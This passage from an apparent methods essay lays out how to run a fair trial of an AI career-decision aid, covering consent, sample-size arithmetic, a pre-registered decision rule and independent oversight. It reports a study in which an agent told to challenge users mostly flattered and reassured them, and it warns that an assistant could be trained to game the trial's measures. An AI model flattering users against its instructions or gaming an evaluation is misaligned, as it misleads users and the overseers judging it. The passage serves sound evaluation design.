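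Fisher and colleagues told participants that they would be using AI but not that it might be biased. They explained the bias afterwards and let people withdraw, and nobody did. That was reasonable for obscure policies and an imaginary city budget. It is harder to justify when participants might make real decisions, such as resigning from a job, because withdrawing from the study wouldn't undo them.

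If the trial uses real job offers, the consent form should say that some versions give more attention to one side. Disclosing this needn't ruin the test, since participants who recognised the bias in Fisher and colleagues' experiment seemed no less affected by it. As soon as people in the emphasis groups state their preference, they should be told which version they had and given the questions it neglected. They should also agree not to answer their employer for 48 hours. An independent monitor should be able to stop the trial.

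Even so, the correction might not remove all of the influence. It also makes these groups' later results hard to interpret, so the main analysis should exclude data collected from them after that evening. The evaluator should still contact them a week later to check that nobody has been harmed.

### Collecting the answers outside the assistant

A separate research team should collect all the outcomes, and neither the developer nor the assistant should see them during the trial.

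| When | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Values, leaning, knowledge of the offer, mood, expected satisfaction |
| Same evening | Preference, knowledge, certainty, opinion of the assistant |
| One week, before signing | Preference and values, asked afresh, with reasons |
| One month | Written advice to a friend, and a small real decision made without the assistant |
| Six months and one year | What they did, how they are, and how their partner is |

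*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, separately measured people's opinions of the AI, their awareness of its influence and changes in their decisions. The trial should do the same.

The trial would have two main outcomes. The first is whether a participant's preference at one week fits the values she stated before using the aid. If her values have changed, two scorers who don't know which group she was in read her reasons. They use her new values instead if she has learned a checkable fact that explains the change, such as how ill her partner's father is. The researchers should report the results with and without these exceptions. The second outcome is how many relevant reasons she gives on both sides when she writes to the friend. The researchers should remove any mention of the assistant from her text and ask the scorers to guess each writer's group, to check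 that they can't tell.

Preferences recorded at the start can also be used to assess later outcomes. Baier (2026) registered a trial, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, with about 4,000 young jobseekers. It will score the job each person has after six to nine months by how well it matches the preferences they stated before receiving guidance. The trial has no results yet. The same score would show whether the woman's job has what she originally wanted, but it would count against the aid if she had sincerely changed her mind.

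The researchers also need to check that the aid did what its developer intended. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed 17,930 turns from a career-reflection trial that compared a GPT-4o agent with a written form. In the larger of its two studies, the agent was instructed to ask "gently challenging" questions and not to be overly agreeable. It challenged users in 1.2% of its turns and praised or reassured them in 51.7%. More than half of its users were never challenged. If the woman's assistant behaved like this, a disappointing result would provide little evidence about careful questioning.

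In that study, the agent's users finished slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who used the form. Doubt was highest among the users the agent had most often asked to decide. But the agent asked again when people hesitated, so their indecision may have caused both the repeated requests and the doubt. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning some users an assistant that can ask only once per decision.

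### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups of equal size, this requires

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise in the share of people whose choice matches their values from 50% to 60%, the calculation is

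people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

or about 390 with a slightly more cautious formula.

| Difference to detect | Complete results per group | To recruit if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 393 | 492 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | about 100 | 125 |
| Matches rising from 50% to 60% | about 390 | 488 |

Measuring several outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If success on any one of five independent outcomes counted as a benefit, a useless aid would have a 23% chance of passing. Baier addresses this by grouping related outcomes and correcting for multiple tests within each group.

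A stricter rule requires the aid to beat both the questionnaire and the hobby chat on both main outcomes. An aid that doesn't work is much less likely to pass this rule, but a good aid could easily fail it. If each of the four comparisons had an 80% chance of success and they were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 640 complete results per group for effects of the size in the first and third rows. Each group would then need 800 recruits if 20% drop out, or 1,024 if only 62.5% of the people randomised are analysed, as in the study by Schimpf and colleagues.

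The two emphasis groups need a different calculation, because failing to detect a gap doesn't show that it is small. If the true gap is zero, the trial needs about 525 complete results in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under ten points. Few people should drop out in one evening, so 550 recruits per group would probably be enough. The whole trial would need 3 × 800 + 2 × 550 = 3,500 people, which is more than took part in the UK trial of personal advice but fewer than are planned for the Kenyan trial.

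### A decision rule written before the results

The evaluator should publish the rule before anyone sees the data. "Clearly" here means the whole 95% interval is on one side of the stated limit.

| Verdict | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Benefit | The aid clearly beats both the questionnaire and the hobby chat on both main outcomes, and passes the safety checks |
| Benefit from the questions, not shown for the AI | The aid clearly beats the hobby chat on both main outcomes and passes the safety checks, but does not clearly beat the questionnaire on both |
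| Harm | The aid is clearly worse than either comparison group on a main outcome, the later unaided decision or wellbeing, or the emphasis gap is clearly above ten points |
| No verdict | Anything else |

To pass the safety checks, the aid must have an emphasis gap clearly below ten points in either direction. The results must also rule out a fall of more than ten points in the share of participants who look up a fact they need for the unaided decision, and a fall of more than 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing at six months. With 500 people remaining in each group at six months, the interval for wellbeing would extend about 0.12 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

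A large emphasis gap counts as harm even if the neutral version is well balanced, because that balance would depend on small details of how the assistant asks its questions. Nepal and colleagues' results show that careful instructions don't guarantee careful behaviour.

The harm rule includes eight comparisons besides the emphasis gap. If the comparisons were independent, a harmless aid could fail at least one by chance in about 18% of trials. Correcting for multiple comparisons would reduce these false alarms but also make the trial miss more real harm. An evaluator could reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, provided they state this in the rule in advance.

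The rule leaves out certainty and satisfaction because flattery can raise both. It requires two different main outcomes because a researcher who could choose a single outcome after seeing the results might be able to declare either method the winner. For example, *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026) found in a study of 111 Chinese students that an AI improved value clarity, authenticity and the sense of agency, while questionnaire prompts improved wise reasoning.

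Expert opinion can't replace a rule for deciding whether an aid works. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recorded people's initial leanings on 30 kinds of decision before some of them talked to a moderately sycophantic chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings. On average, it did the opposite, bringing the choices of people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. People's confidence also rose on decisions with no right answer, where Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't measure whether the choices had improved.

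The rule should also specify how to interpret different patterns. In Baier's registration, lasting gains in match quality count as a sign that guidance informed people. If people follow the advice eagerly at first but later regret it more and are less likely to stick with it, that counts as a sign of persuasion.

### Keeping the measures out of training

The developer must not use the trial's questions, scoring rules or results to train the assistant, or to choose between versions of it. An assistant trained on the writing task could learn to give users a tidy list of reasons for each side, which they could repeat to the friend a month later.

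Choosing between versions can mislead even without training. Suppose a developer tests ten equally useless versions, each on 100 people with a separate comparison group of 100. By chance alone, the best will seem to help by about 0.22 standard deviations on average. Testing the winner on new people would expose that error, but a version that won by flattering people in a way the measure rewards would score well again. The evaluator should therefore write new questions for the final trial and replace them before testing the next version.

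A university or public body with no stake in the product should run the trial. The developer can help pay for it and should supply a fixed version of the assistant, since companies can change a model during a trial. The researchers should hold the data and have the right to publish whatever they find.

### What a small team can afford

A small team can begin by checking transcripts, such as by counting how often the aid raises a consideration the user hasn't mentioned. The team can then test the two emphasis versions on invented offers. Detecting a 20-percentage-point gap around 50% takes about 95 people per version. Paying 190 people for an hour each at $15, the hourly rate Fisher and colleagues paid, would cost $2,850 before fees.

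People with real decisions to make are harder to find, but Tarvirdians and colleagues recruited 62 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. With about 100 people per group, a trial comparing the aid with a questionnaire could detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A trial that size might reveal a serious fault, but it would probably miss a modest benefit. Detecting a difference of 0.08, as in the goal-setting trial, would take about 2,450 people per group.

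No small team could run the full trial alone, but several could share it. If eight teams each recruited 100 people for each of the three main groups, and 80 in each group finished, the teams would have the 640 complete results per group needed for the benefit verdict. They would all have to use the same version of the aid, the same questions and the same decision rule, and wait until every team had finished before looking at the results.
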